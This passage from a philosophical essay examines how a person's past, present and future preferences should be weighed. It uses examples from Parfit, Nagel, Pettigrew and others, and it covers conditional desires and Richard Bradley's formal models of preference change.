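Writing the poems would also be a bad way to give the boy what he wanted. Asker notes that people who want to remain Buddhists in old age, whatever they may want by then, would still prefer to go on wanting it. The young Parfit presumably hoped for a life in which he loved poetry. Poems written reluctantly, out of duty to his childhood wish, would give him little of that life, which is part of why writing them seems odd.

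A distinction of David Boonin's, which Asker discusses, might also explain some of it. Making someone's life as a whole go worse is different from making the rest of it go worse. When we picture an ageing philosopher struggling with a sonnet, we may be thinking only of the rest of his life. Self-interest Theorists cannot consider only the rest of his life, because their theory is concerned with his life as a whole.

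A fairer test of an old desire is a case where fulfilling it requires no sacrifice. Kauppinen imagines someone who has given up trying to publish a collection of poems, which a friend then places with a good publisher. Kauppinen thinks there is something to be said for this from the poet's own point of view, because it makes his earlier efforts a success. On this view, the success matters because he pursued a worthwhile aim, and it matters more the more effort and skill he put into it. The past preference alone would count for nothing.

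On this account, the donor need not be committing the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because one has already spent time or money on it, if he keeps supporting Venice. Kauppinen counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing the person can still do will make a noteworthy difference to its value for them. Maria's ticket is probably sunk, since buying it took little effort and using it will not make the purchase much more worthwhile. The donor's fifty years of support are not sunk if his help can still decide whether that support succeeds.

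Kauppinen's account fits the case of the two donors who die in the same week better than a rule about abandoned desires does. But some of the examples do not isolate lost desires. In one, Kathy, a biologist, has campaigned successfully for nine years against a company's genetically modified cattle feed. She can now choose between two equally attractive jobs, one of them with the company, which would reverse what she achieved if she joined. Joining seems bad for her, even if she could take a pill and forget her campaign. However, nothing in the story suggests that she has stopped caring about the cattle, so her present values may explain why joining seems bad for her.

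We can suppose that the man of fifty in Brandt's roller coaster example does not mind whether he has the ride or the dinner. He wanted the ride as a child but never did anything about it. Some people may feel that this childhood desire should tip the balance, though perhaps only out of affection for the boy, and others will feel that he might as well toss a coin. On this evidence, a past desire that its holder never acted on can at most break a tie. There is a better case for giving some weight to a desire that its holder worked to fulfil, so how much weight the former poet should give his younger self's desire depends on whether he wrote anything then.

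A Self-interest Theorist who counts the boy's wish at a tenth of its strength because it is past abandons temporal neutrality, just as ignoring it would. To avoid Parfit's dilemma, the theorist needs another reason for the discount, such as the poet's lack of effort or the fact that he would get the poems only after he had stopped wanting them.

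## Nagel's young man and Parfit's Russian nobleman: expecting values one now rejects

The former poet still thought well of poetry after he stopped wanting to write it. A different problem arises when people expect to have desires they now think are mistaken. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel describes a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions. He believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity instead.

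Nagel holds that reasons are timeless, so a person who will have a reason to do something later has a reason to prepare for it now. For example, someone who will be hungry on a train has a reason to pack sandwiches before the trip. It is less clear what follows when a person's values will change. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, quotes a passage in which Nagel considers someone who will come to accept principles that he now finds pernicious. Nagel doubts that this person's present beliefs give him any grounds for judging what he will have reason to do later. If they don't, prudence may not apply to his case.

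Nagel allows the young man two responses. The young man may be so convinced that his future values are worthless that he gives them no weight and takes his present values to be valid for his middle age too, whatever he thinks of them by then. Or he may treat both sets of values as preferences, under the higher principle "Live in the life-style of your choice". In that case he should keep his options open, perhaps by finishing his degree even though the thought of an office bores him.

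### Parfit's argument against equal weight

The Self-interest Theory requires the young man to keep his options open, because it gives equal weight to present and future desires. According to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, this means he must not sign a petition that might embarrass his more conservative later self or limit his opportunities, unless an impartial calculation favours signing. Suppose, with invented figures, that his desire to sign has a strength of 6, and that signing would lose him a post he would want at forty-five with a strength of 10. If he is 70 per cent sure that his values will change, the expected loss is 7, which outweighs 6, so he should not sign. Under the theory, he can discount the later desire because it might never arise, but not because he finds the wish for status contemptible.

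Parfit thinks nobody who believes that values can be better or worse justified can accept this. He compares values with beliefs. I cannot honestly say that something is true but that I do not believe it, though I can honestly say that it is true but that I used to deny it or may one day deny it. My present beliefs therefore have a special status for me that my past and future ones lack. In the same way, the young man must give priority to the values he now thinks justified. Parfit calls it clearly irrational, and perhaps logically impossible, to give the same weight to values one thinks contemptible. Even if some values are valid at all times, the best the young man can do is act on the ones he now believes to be valid, as the Present-aim Theory requires.

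This argument leaves the young man with other reasons to prepare for middle age. If he is poor at forty-five he will be miserable, and he can want to avoid that misery now even if he doesn't think wealth is worth wanting. The argument also has less force if he is unsure of his present values. A young man who merely finds security dull may suspect that it matters more than he feels it does, and if he then gives it some weight, he is acting on his present opinion.

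Parfit says he is discussing what it is rational to do given one's beliefs. Brink defends temporal neutrality as a claim about what people in fact have most reason to do, whether or not they can see it. For Brink, what the young man should do depends on how good his conflicting ideals are. If the later ones are better, he has no reason to act on his present ones. If both are worthless, he should look for a third. If they are about equally valuable, he should try to achieve substantial success in both, even if he has to pursue each less wholeheartedly. Brink's example is an athlete whose sporting career may undermine the education and health needed for later success. Where no good compromise exists, Brink would allow the person to settle for modest success in both ideals, or to choose one by a fair procedure, such as a coin toss, and pursue it without reserve.

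This kind of neutrality is more plausible than the one Parfit attacks, but adopting it means conceding a good deal to him. It gives equal weight only to ideals worth having, not to everything a person will want, and someone making a decision has to rely on present judgement to tell which ideals those are.

### Growing wiser or growing worse

People often expect to become wiser, but Parfit argues that this gives them no reason to defer to later values they now reject. If I believe I am always growing wiser and can predict a particular change of mind, he says, I have in effect already changed my mind. If the young man thinks he will be right about security at forty-five, he already thinks that security matters.

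The reply depends on knowing which way one's mind will change. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives an example in which the person does not know. He is working out the view that a person's values are estimates of what is objectively valuable. Effie, who is twenty, is deciding whether to join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is worth either 9 or 1, with equal probability, and a civilian's life 5. Her estimate for soldiering is therefore 5, and she is indifferent. She expects that by thirty she will be 90 per cent confident of one of the two figures, but she cannot tell which. Her estimate will then be either 8.2 or 1.8:

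- 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2
- 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8

The average of these is 5, which is her estimate today. Effie conforms to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present confidence in a claim to equal the average of the confidence levels they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. She has no conflict to resolve, because she has already taken her possible later opinions into account.

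Nagel's young man does know which way he will change, so the Reflection Principle implies that he should adopt his later values now. Pettigrew's character Fernando also knows how he will change. His pension scheme offers to commit him irrevocably to giving a tenth of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He would like to accept, but he knows that on retirement he will prefer to give the money to his children. The principle implies that he is irrational to keep favouring charity. Pettigrew finds the principle too restrictive and concludes that a person should decide by their present opinions, as long as these take proper account of past and expected ones.

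The case for deferring to later opinions assumes that they will be better informed, but Fernando may learn nothing new about charities or children before he retires. Parfit points out that values can also get worse. "The loss of ideals is commonplace," he writes, and many poets make worse selections from their own work with each edition. People who think their values are getting worse should give more weight to what they used to value. Parfit adds that they would still believe what they used to believe, even if they cared about it less, so here too they would be acting on a present belief.

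If values can be justified, a predicted change is evidence for the later values only to the extent that its cause makes people better judges. Brink's earlier paper *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) gives the example of middle age and parenthood, which often temper youthful radicalism with a concern for comfort and security. Looking after a child might teach the young man why security matters, or it might leave him too tired for anything else. He has a reason to defer to his later self in the first case, but little reason in the second.

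### Why trust today's view?

Parfit doubts that people are, in general, either more or less likely to grow wiser than to decline. This suggests a sceptical argument for giving equal weight to present and future values after all, since it seems arrogant of the young man to assume that he is more likely to be right at twenty-five than at forty-five.

Parfit replies that this argument does not help the Self-interest Theorist, because it also applies to other people. If the young man has no grounds for trusting his present view over his later one, he may have no grounds for trusting his own view over anyone else's. He should then give equal weight to the values of everyone he thinks is as likely to be right as he is. If the argument fails, he can favour his own values over other people's, but by the same reasoning he can favour his present values over his later ones. Either way, the Self-interest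 Theory's middle position is again unstable.

Parfit does not say which outcome is correct. He takes the charge of arrogance seriously, but he also thinks it may be absurd to tell people that they must not value more what they value more. Taking that demand seriously might undermine their belief in any of their values.

A Self-interest Theorist could answer that the young man's later values matter because he will have to live by them, whereas he will never have to live by a stranger's. Brink gives a similar reason for treating one's own future differently from other people's lives. Someone who makes a sacrifice now for a later benefit is compensated, because the same person gets the benefit. But whether the young man is compensated depends on the values in dispute, since a good pension may make up for a dull youth by the standards he will have at forty-five but does not by his present ones.

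This answer is also no reason to think that his later values are more likely to be right. His later self is not obviously a better judge of values than other thoughtful people of forty-five, and the young man can talk to them now.

### If values cannot be justified

Someone who is an anti-realist about all values, not just moral ones, cannot treat the young man's later values as evidence of what is worth valuing. On this view, his future love of security would not show that security is worth loving, just as a future craving for liquorice would not show that liquorice is worth craving. Pettigrew asks whether we would use the old values or the new ones to judge that someone's values had improved, if they were already rational. Parfit's comparison with belief does not apply, since it assumes that values can be more or less justified. But an anti-realist can still defend both of Nagel's responses.

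MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, gives a strong defence of dismissing the later values. He follows Hume in holding that people's reasons come from their desires, and argues that a value gives its holder reasons only while he holds it. The young man wants a life of risk. He would be less likely to live such a life if he came to love security instead, so his present values give him no reason to change. They also do not require him to make things easier for his older self. If the change comes anyway, as an inevitable part of growing older, he will then have reason to seek security and none to seek risk. He never has to serve both sets of values at once, so they do not make conflicting demands on him.

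Nagel objected that a theory of this kind can justify people in doing things that they expect to have reason to undo. MacIntosh accepts this but does not think it absurd, because at each time they act on the reasons they have then. A man who spends his twenties wrecking what he will spend his forties rebuilding has wasted effort over his life as a whole. But he has made a mistake only if he ought to judge his actions from the standpoint of his whole life, which MacIntosh denies.

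Someone who reasons in MacIntosh's way may still plan carefully for the future. In one of his examples, a person most wants a demanding career, would settle next for a less demanding one, and least wants a series of temporary jobs. The person also expects to develop a strong desire for children, which would probably ruin the demanding career. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 7 and 2 to this person now, and the chance of ruin is 80 per cent. Training for the demanding career is then worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so the less demanding one, worth 7, is the better choice. The future desire affects the decision much as bad weather would affect a plan for a picnic. It changes what is likely to happen, but it does not determine what the person should want.

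Bricker's account of prudence is closer to Nagel's other response, which treats all the values as preferences. It applies no outside standard of what is good. Observers who disagree about the value of wealth can still agree on whether a man who sought it all his life lived prudently, because they judge him by what he valued. When a person's values change, Bricker combines the rankings they held at different times into a single "timeless" ranking, which they may never have held. The man who looked back on his youth with disgust would have lived more prudently if he had satisfied both his earlier and later selves, perhaps by becoming an old man who could accept his youthful goals. Nagel's young man could likewise choose risks that leave a respectable career open, or try to remain someone who would not regret having taken them.

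Bricker does not discuss whether it is rational to be prudent, so the anti-realist still has to explain why the young man should care about this combined ranking. Even if no values are better justified than others, it does not follow that he should be neutral between his own values at different times. He still cares about risk and not about security, and if there are no independent truths about value, there is none that requires him to be impartial. "Live in the life-style of your choice" is itself a value, which he may not hold.

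An appeal to something the young man already wants is more promising. He may wish his later self well the way parents wish their children well, hoping they get what they want even if their tastes seem dull. MacIntosh accepts that such a wish gives a person reason to provide for future desires. Most people have this wish to some degree, so most anti-realists have reason to keep some options open. But the wish probably has limits, as a parent's goodwill does. It may extend to a love of tranquillity but not to political views the young man finds vicious. On this view, someone who lacked the wish altogether would not be making a mistake.

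### The Russian nobleman

Nagel's young man only has to decide how much to provide for his later self, whereas Parfit imagines someone who tries to thwart his later self. In Parfit (1973), *Later selves and moral principles*, a nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he tells her, and if he loses them, she should think that he no longer exists. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

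People can normally release others from promises made to them. Parfit gives the example of someone who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. Addiction clouds his judgement, so his begging may not release the friend, but the Russian is thinking clearly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares the usual power to release someone from a promise to a general's authority. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

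Parfit thinks the wife can regard herself as still bound only if the man now asking is in some sense not the man she made the promise to. He takes personal identity over time to consist in psychological connections, such as those of memory, intention and character. Because these connections can be stronger or weaker, we can speak of one person's successive selves. The wife may feel that the young man she loved has gone, and that her promise to him still binds her, as a promise to a dead friend to help his children would. Beck notes in *Going Narrative* that Parfit claims only that she might plausibly see things this way, which leaves room for her to think that her husband has released her.

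The idea of successive selves supports the young man's wishes less than it seems to. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that on Parfit's account people can bind only themselves. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed over twenty years too, so her promise may bind her less. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories, projects and character traits. She made her promise to all of him, not just to the socialist, so he still has some power to release her from it.

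Brink goes further and denies that the change replaces one self with another. On his view, revising one's own ideals is itself a psychological connection between the earlier and later person, unless someone else manipulates the change. He also argues that if weaker connections gave people less reason to care about their future selves, a neo-Nazi would have less self-interested reason to become tolerant, which seems wrong. The young Russian's plan assumes that he himself will inherit. This fits Korsgaard's claim in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that we have practical reasons to regard ourselves as the same agent over time even if no deep fact makes us so.

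If the two selves are distinct, the young man was disposing of someone else's land, and if they are the same person, the older man can release his wife from her promise. She may do better to ask why he changed his mind. Beck discusses Marya Schechtman's variations on the story. In one, the Russian learns that the peasants would use the wealth in a way that perpetuates their own subjugation. His wife can then revoke the document out of loyalty to the young man, since he wanted to help the peasants. But if her husband has simply grown fond of being rich, his request gives her no reason to think the young man was wrong, though it does show what he wants now.

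Families face a similar question when dementia changes someone's values. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, asks whether people making decisions for someone with dementia should consider that person's former values, even though we do not ordinarily consult what people used to care about. One argument for considering them is that dementia may have caused the person to lose their grasp of what mattered to them. This argument does not apply to the Russian.

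If the wife believes the peasants ought to have the land, she has a reason to refuse that does not depend on which of her husband's selves she should be loyal to. An anti-realist wife can also refuse because she cares about the peasants, or about keeping her word. Readers may side with the young man for similar reasons. In the 1973 version, the young man asks his wife to regard the older man only as "his later self", but by 1984 Parfit had changed this to "his corrupted later self", which encourages readers to side with the young man.

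We can test whether loyalty to the earlier self is what matters by reversing the story. Suppose the young man is a snob who fears he may become generous. He makes his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, and in middle age he asks her to let him do so. If loyalty to the earlier self were what mattered, she would be just as bound to refuse, but few people would think she was. If she had no view about who should own the land, she would have only his old request and his present one to go on. Since he is thinking clearly, the usual rule about promises favours the present one.

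## The evening swim: do conditional preferences remove the conflict?

The young nobleman wanted his wife to ignore whatever he might ask for later, but people making plans often want their later preferences to count. Parfit's example is someone, here called Leo, who wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to by then. If the moon comes up and Leo would rather stay on the beach, nobody has to choose between his afternoon preference and his evening one, because he wanted the swim only on a condition that has failed.

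Maria may want to attend the festival only on the condition that she still wants to when it takes place. If every now-for-then preference were conditional in this way, none could conflict with a then-for-then preference. How much of the problem this solves depends on how such conditions work and how many preferences have them.

### Fulfilled, frustrated or lapsed

Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, describes a standard view on which a desire relates a person to a proposition (something that can be true or false), such as "Leo swims tonight". The desire is fulfilled if the proposition is true and frustrated otherwise.

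Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argued in 2008 that this view cannot account for desires that are conditional on their own persistence. Shaw reconstructs their argument with Tom, who wants to eat and then loses his appetite. The standard view implies that Tom fulfills his earlier desire if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, and frustrates it if he goes to bed without eating, but neither implication seems right.

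The simplest ways of writing the condition into what Tom wants do not solve the problem. If he wants to be eating and still wanting to eat, then losing his appetite frustrates his desire. If he wants it to be true that he either eats or has stopped wanting to, then losing his appetite fulfils his desire, and he could get what he wanted by taking an appetite suppressant. McDaniel and Ben Bradley gave counterexamples to many versions that are more elaborate.

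They concluded that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. If the condition holds, the desire is fulfilled when its object comes about and frustrated when it does not. If the condition fails, they call the desire "cancelled". An unconditional desire has a condition that always holds. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) explains their comparison with a conditional bet. If I bet that Leo will enjoy his swim if he goes, and he doesn't go, the bet is off and nobody has won or lost. The condition need not be about the desire itself. A child may want Santa to have a nice Christmas, and since there is no Santa, that desire is neither fulfilled nor frustrated.

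A desire-fulfilment theorist would naturally go on to count a lapsed desire as zero. Suppose, with invented figures on a common scale, that Maria's March wish to go to the festival has a strength of 4 and her August wish to stay at home has a strength of 3, and that a frustrated desire counts against an outcome as much as a fulfilled one counts for it. If the March wish is unconditional, going is worth 4 − 3 = 1 and staying is worth 3 − 4 = −1. If it was conditional and has lapsed, going is worth −3 and staying is worth 3. The condition therefore changes the better outcome from going to staying, and the theorist doesn't have to decide how much past desires matter in general.

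It is easy to mistake an unconditional desire for a conditional one. McDaniel and Ben Bradley suggested that an ordinary desire, such as for Bob to be happy, is conditional on its not having terrible consequences. The blogger replied that someone who gives up Bob's happiness to prevent a billion deaths still wants Bob to be happy and will be sorry that he isn't, so the desire is outweighed but has not lapsed. Ben Bradley agreed in a comment on the post. Similarly, if Maria stays at home in August to look after a sick friend but still longs to be at the festival, her March wish is frustrated. It lapses only if she has stopped wanting to go.

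A conditional desire is also more than a preference about what happens if the condition holds. Someone with a painful fatal disease may prefer a quick death to a slow one without desiring a quick death, because they want to be free of the disease. Ben Bradley said that desires are somehow "warmer", like urges, while preferences can result from urges, dislikes or value judgements. The distinction hardly matters for Leo, but it does matter for people whose plans rest on a judgement about how to live.

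### Shaw's defence of the standard view

Shaw thinks that the argument about Tom relies on an ambiguity. "Satisfied" can mean that the thing he wanted has come about. It can also mean that his desire has ended in the way such desires normally end, as hunger does when someone eats enough. A person with an insatiable appetite gets to eat, but the hunger doesn't end. A pill that removes hunger ends the desire without satisfying it. (Shaw separates three senses in all, because "the thing wanted has come about" can describe either the thing or the state of wanting it.)

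When Tom eats out of politeness, we can call his desire satisfied in the sense that what he wanted has come about. We can't call it satisfied in the sense that the meal ended his hunger, because the hunger had already gone. These two claims don't contradict each other. When Tom goes to bed without eating, his desire is unsatisfied in both senses. If "frustrated" is supposed to mean something more, such as that he feels frustrated, defenders of the standard view can say "unsatisfied" instead. Shaw concludes that Tom's case gives us no reason to add a third category, but allows that McDaniel and Ben Bradley's theory may still be justified if it solves other puzzles.

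This is a good defence of a view about what desires are, but it leaves a theorist of well-being with a choice. If well-being depends on the wanted thing coming about, then Tom benefits from a dinner he no longer wants. If it depends on the desire ending normally, then many important desires are excluded, since a father's wish for his daughters to be happy does not end once they are happy. Either way, the theorist needs a further rule about which lost desires count.

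Shaw suggests that such a rule is about reasons, and reads Parfit this way. Calling a desire conditional on its own persistence would be trivial if it meant only that its object is desired as long as someone desires it, since that is true of every desire. On Shaw's reading, once Leo no longer wants to swim, his past desire gives neither him nor anyone else a reason to see that he swims. But if Alice wanted a particular song at her funeral, her executor has some reason to play it after her death. Shaw leaves open why some desires go on giving reasons and others do not.

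On this reading, saying that Leo's old desire was conditional cannot explain why he may ignore it, because calling it conditional just means that he may ignore it. McDaniel and Ben Bradley's theory offers an explanation based on a fact about Leo's state of mind in the afternoon, but that explanation is only as good as our evidence for the fact.

The blogger tests whether a desire is conditional by asking the person at the time. Someone who wants an ice cream later will say "of course not" when asked whether they want it even if they no longer feel like it by then. The test works less well when the person hasn't considered the matter. In *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), the same blogger reports Liz Harman's suggestion that a child who wants to be a fireman when grown up has an unconditional desire that the child hasn't thought through. The blogger prefers to call the desire conditional, because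 this neatly explains why the adult loses nothing by becoming something else. But that argument assumes that the adult loses nothing, and someone who doubts this, as a defender of past desires might, has no reason to accept the condition. And Brandt's six-year-old, if asked whether he wanted a roller-coaster ride at fifty even if he had gone off roller coasters, might well have said yes.

### Ideals that do not lapse

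If a woman of thirty were asked whether she wants to be honest at sixty even if she has stopped caring about honesty by then, she would probably say that she wants it most in that case, because she will need less help to be honest if she still cares. Her wish does not depend on her continuing to have it. If she is a contented liar at sixty, the wish is frustrated, and McDaniel and Bradley's theory gives no reason to ignore it. Her now-for-then preference for honesty still conflicts with her then-for-then preference for lying, so the appeal to conditional desires does not remove the conflict in her case.

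Parfit's Venice donor and former poet also had desires that were not conditional on their lasting. The conditions therefore remove conflicts about swims and ice creams, which few people found troubling, but leave conflicts about convictions, which are the difficult ones, as Brandt's example of the dying sceptic shows.

People can also want the same thing both conditionally and unconditionally. Maria may have wanted to go to the festival because she expected to enjoy it, and also because she hoped never to become someone who stays at home. If so, when she loses her taste for crowds, her wish to enjoy herself lapses, but her hope is disappointed. Asking whether her wish to go was conditional is then misleading, because it treats two wishes as one.

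The woman of thirty might accept a different condition. If she is reasonable, she may want to be honest at sixty unless she finds out that she was wrong about honesty. This condition depends on why she stops caring about honesty rather than on whether she stops. If she learns that a comforting lie often spares dying people needless fear, she can accept that her old rule has been replaced by a better one. If she starts lying for her own gain, her younger self would feel betrayed. But at sixty she may describe her change of heart as something she has learnt, so the condition helps only if we can tell learning from other kinds of change.

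### Richard Bradley's three models

The decision theorist Richard Bradley (not Ben Bradley) gives a precise account of that difference. He asks how all of a person's preferences should change together when some of them do, rather than attaching conditions to single desires. His answer is to hold certain conditional judgements fixed.

Richard Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) builds on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which represents a person by degrees of belief (p) and degrees of desire, or desirabilities (v). A prospect's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it might come true, weighted by how likely each is. Bradley recommends giving anything already certain a desirability of zero, because it would not be news.

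Suppose Leo likes swimming in warm water and hates it in cold. In the afternoon he is 80 per cent sure that the water will be warm, and he thinks he has a 50 per cent chance of swimming, whether it is warm or cold. A warm swim has a desirability of 4 for him, a cold swim −6, and an evening ashore −2 whatever the temperature. The desirability of swimming is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, and that of staying ashore is −2, so he wants to swim.

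Leo also has conditional preferences. Supposing the water is cold, he prefers to stay ashore, since −2 is better than −6. Richard Bradley stresses that a conditional preference is an attitude someone has now, on a supposition, and not a prediction of the attitude they would have if they found the supposition to be true. His example is a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Once the guest has telephoned and found out, they should adopt the preference they already had for that case.

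This is classical conditioning, the simplest of the three models. If a person learns that A is true and nothing else, the new beliefs q and desirabilities w for any prospect X are:

- q(X) = p(X and A) / p(A)
- w(X) = v(X and A) − v(A)

The desirability of cold water is 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × (−2) = −4. If Leo learns that the water is cold, swimming has a desirability of −6 − (−4) = −2 and staying ashore −2 − (−4) = 2, so he now wants to stay ashore.

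Often the evidence is less definite. Leo may see a friend come out of the sea shivering and conclude only that the water is probably cold. For such cases Jeffrey proposed a rule for revising beliefs, and Richard Bradley worked out what it implies for desires. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the possibilities whose probabilities have shifted, then:

- q(X) = Σ p(X given Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)
- w(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ given X) − k, where k = Σ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

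The term k measures how much better or worse the world has turned out than the person expected. Subtracting it from every option never changes their order. If Leo now thinks the water is 70 per cent likely to be cold, then k = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−4) = −2.5, where 1 is the desirability of warm water and −4 is the desirability of cold water. Swimming gets 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−6) + 2.5 = −0.5, and staying ashore gets −2 + 2.5 = 0.5.

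In both models a change of belief drives the change of preference. Generalised conditioning also lets the desirabilities of the Aᵢ change for other reasons. Its formula for beliefs is the same as Jeffrey's, and its formula for desires is:

- w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × q(Aᵢ given X)

Suppose that Leo learns nothing about the water but loses his taste for swimming, so that swimming falls from 2 to −3 and staying ashore rises from −2 to 3. The formula gives 4 + (−3) − 2 = −1 for a warm swim and −6 + (−3) − 2 = −11 for a cold one. He would now rather stay ashore even if he were certain the water was warm. He still prefers a warm swim to a cold one by 10, as before, because the model holds fixed his judgements about what would make a swim better or worse.

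| | Swim | Stay ashore |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 2 | −2 |
| Learns that the water is cold | −2 | 2 |
| Thinks it 70 per cent likely to be cold | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loses his taste for swimming | −3 | 3 |

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), Richard Bradley uses three models to assess the economist Gary Becker's thesis that fixed and universal tastes can explain behaviour in general. Classical conditioning explains every change of preference by new information and keeps the person's fundamental beliefs and desires fixed. Jeffrey conditioning also lets the fundamental beliefs change, but not the fundamental desires. Only generalised conditioning lets both change.

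Anyone who accepts Becker's thesis should therefore expect never to need generalised conditioning. In *Preference Change* (2023), Strohmaier and Messerli think that fundamental preferences sometimes change and that decision theory should take account of this. Their example is someone who wanted to be a firefighter as a child and now prefers to work as a tax accountant.

### When only the information changes

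In the table, Leo's ranking reverses when he learns that the water is cold, but the two rankings don't conflict. In the afternoon he already preferred to stay ashore if the water was cold, as he does in the evening. His general preference for swimming was an average over warm and cold water, and it depended on his thinking that the water would probably be warm.

A friend deciding for Leo whether to hire a boat for the swim can therefore follow his evening preference without overruling his afternoon one. The same holds for Maria if she stays at home because her band has cancelled. Neither case requires weighting the preferences or taking a view about past desires. This also applies to ideals. The woman of thirty can accept in advance that she should give up a particular rule about honesty if it turns out to hurt people, as long as she already cares about not hurting them.

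This reconciliation works only if the information is true. If the friend was shivering because he had a fever, and the water is warm, Leo's evening preference for staying ashore is based on a mistake. Both his earlier self and his evening self would prefer the swim if they knew this.

Conditioning also requires the person's conditional preferences to stay the same, which Richard Bradley calls rigidity. The way someone learns a fact can change those preferences, as when a bout of illness puts a person off oysters for good. Richard Bradley's examples are learning about the effects of alcohol by drinking too much and discovering a poisonous snake in the house by treading on it. If Leo finds out that the water is cold by diving in, he may go off swimming for years, a change his afternoon self need not endorse. Even without such shocks, facts are not always as separable as the formulas require.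 If I see a well-informed neighbour taking the bus, I may infer that it is more punctual than I thought, so my beliefs about what will happen and about its consequences change together. Richard Bradley presents conditioning as an aid to judgement, not as a rule that always applies.

### When the taste itself changes

Leo's loss of interest in swimming is different. In the afternoon he preferred a warm swim to a warm evening ashore, and now he prefers the evening ashore. No fact about the water reconciles these preferences, and in the afternoon he could not have regarded his evening ranking as the ranking he already had, updated with new facts.

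Generalised conditioning describes this change exactly and shows how it spreads to other preferences. Suppose Leo is 90 per cent likely to swim if he packs a towel. If his beliefs stay the same, the desirability of packing one changes by 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 5 = −4. But the formula needs the new desirabilities of swimming and staying ashore as inputs, and it doesn't determine whether the old or the new ones settle which outcome is better for Leo.

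Richard Bradley proves that the relation between the earlier and later states in the model is symmetric. The same formula that turns the afternoon Leo into the evening Leo can turn him back by restoring his liking for swimming, so the model does not privilege the later ranking. According to Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, any change from one coherent set of preferences to another can be represented as generalised conditioning on some set of possibilities. Since the model therefore fits both the nobleman's loss of his ideals and a snob's growing generosity, we cannot use it to judge which of them was an improvement.

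In a draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), Richard Bradley writes that his principles require only consistency, and that it is not his task to tell people what preferences they should have. In later work he defends the principle that people should choose the available option they most prefer. This principle gives Leo an answer at each moment, but the answers differ. That may be enough to guide action, as MacIntosh thought, but it does not settle whether the evening as a whole went well for him.

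Grüne-Yanoff thinks that the model also says too little about how to revise preferences. In his example, a diner prefers Afghan restaurants to Bangladeshi ones, and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus again, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To stay consistent, she must give up at least one other preference, and three new rankings are possible:

- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
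- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

He raises four criticisms. He argues that the model is unrealistic because it starts from new desirabilities for all the options, whereas people often start by changing their minds about one pair. It therefore also omits something important, which is how reversing one preference forces others to change. The diner must already have worked out those changes before she can assign the desirabilities.

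His third criticism is that Richard Bradley's model leaves out information the diner already has. He defends a principle of conservatism, that people should keep their existing preferences unless they have reason to change them. Revising preferences takes effort, old preferences preserve the results of reasoning the person may have forgotten, and long-term plans need some stability. The last of the three rankings reverses all the diner's original comparisons and the others reverse only two, so she should not adopt it without a special reason, but the model treats all three alike. It also cannot represent the difference between someone who prefers Afghan to Chinese and someone who has never compared them, although the second person has one fewer preference to give up.

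Finally, Grüne-Yanoff argues that adding a measure of similarity to the model may produce bad advice. One measure counts how many options get a new desirability. With four restaurants, moving the favourite to the bottom counts as a single change, even though it reverses three comparisons. Another measure adds up the changes in desirability, and on his figures it makes the diner's three rankings equally close to her old one. He prefers a rival model by Sven Ove Hansson, which works directly with pairs of options, but he admits that it has trouble with special reasons for changing a preference. For example, if the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants share a chef, the diner may sensibly change her mind about both.

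The approaches may be closer than this suggests. *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* reports that, under suitable conditions, a rule of changing preferences as little as possible yields ordinary conditioning.

These are good criticisms of the model as a guide to revising preferences, but repairing it would not settle Leo's case. Conservatism concerns which of her other preferences the diner should keep after her taste has changed, and it does not require her to go on eating Afghan food just because she used to prefer it. At most, it gives people a reason to be slow to change.

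### Supposing that one will change

The simpler models can accommodate Leo's change of taste if, in the afternoon, he treats "I will no longer want to swim tonight" as another fact he might learn and asks what he prefers supposing it is true. He prefers to stay ashore. So when he does lose the taste, his evening ranking matches the one he already had for that case. In Richard Bradley's terms, this makes Leo's wish to swim conditional on its own persistence.

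The young nobleman can also form a conditional preference, but it does not remove the conflict. He prefers that the peasants get the land even if he later loses his ideals. The woman of thirty likewise prefers to be honest at sixty even if she will then be happy to lie. Each has a conditional preference about exactly this case, and it differs from the preference they will have later. Neither is inconsistent, because a conditional preference is a present attitude, not a forecast of what they will prefer.

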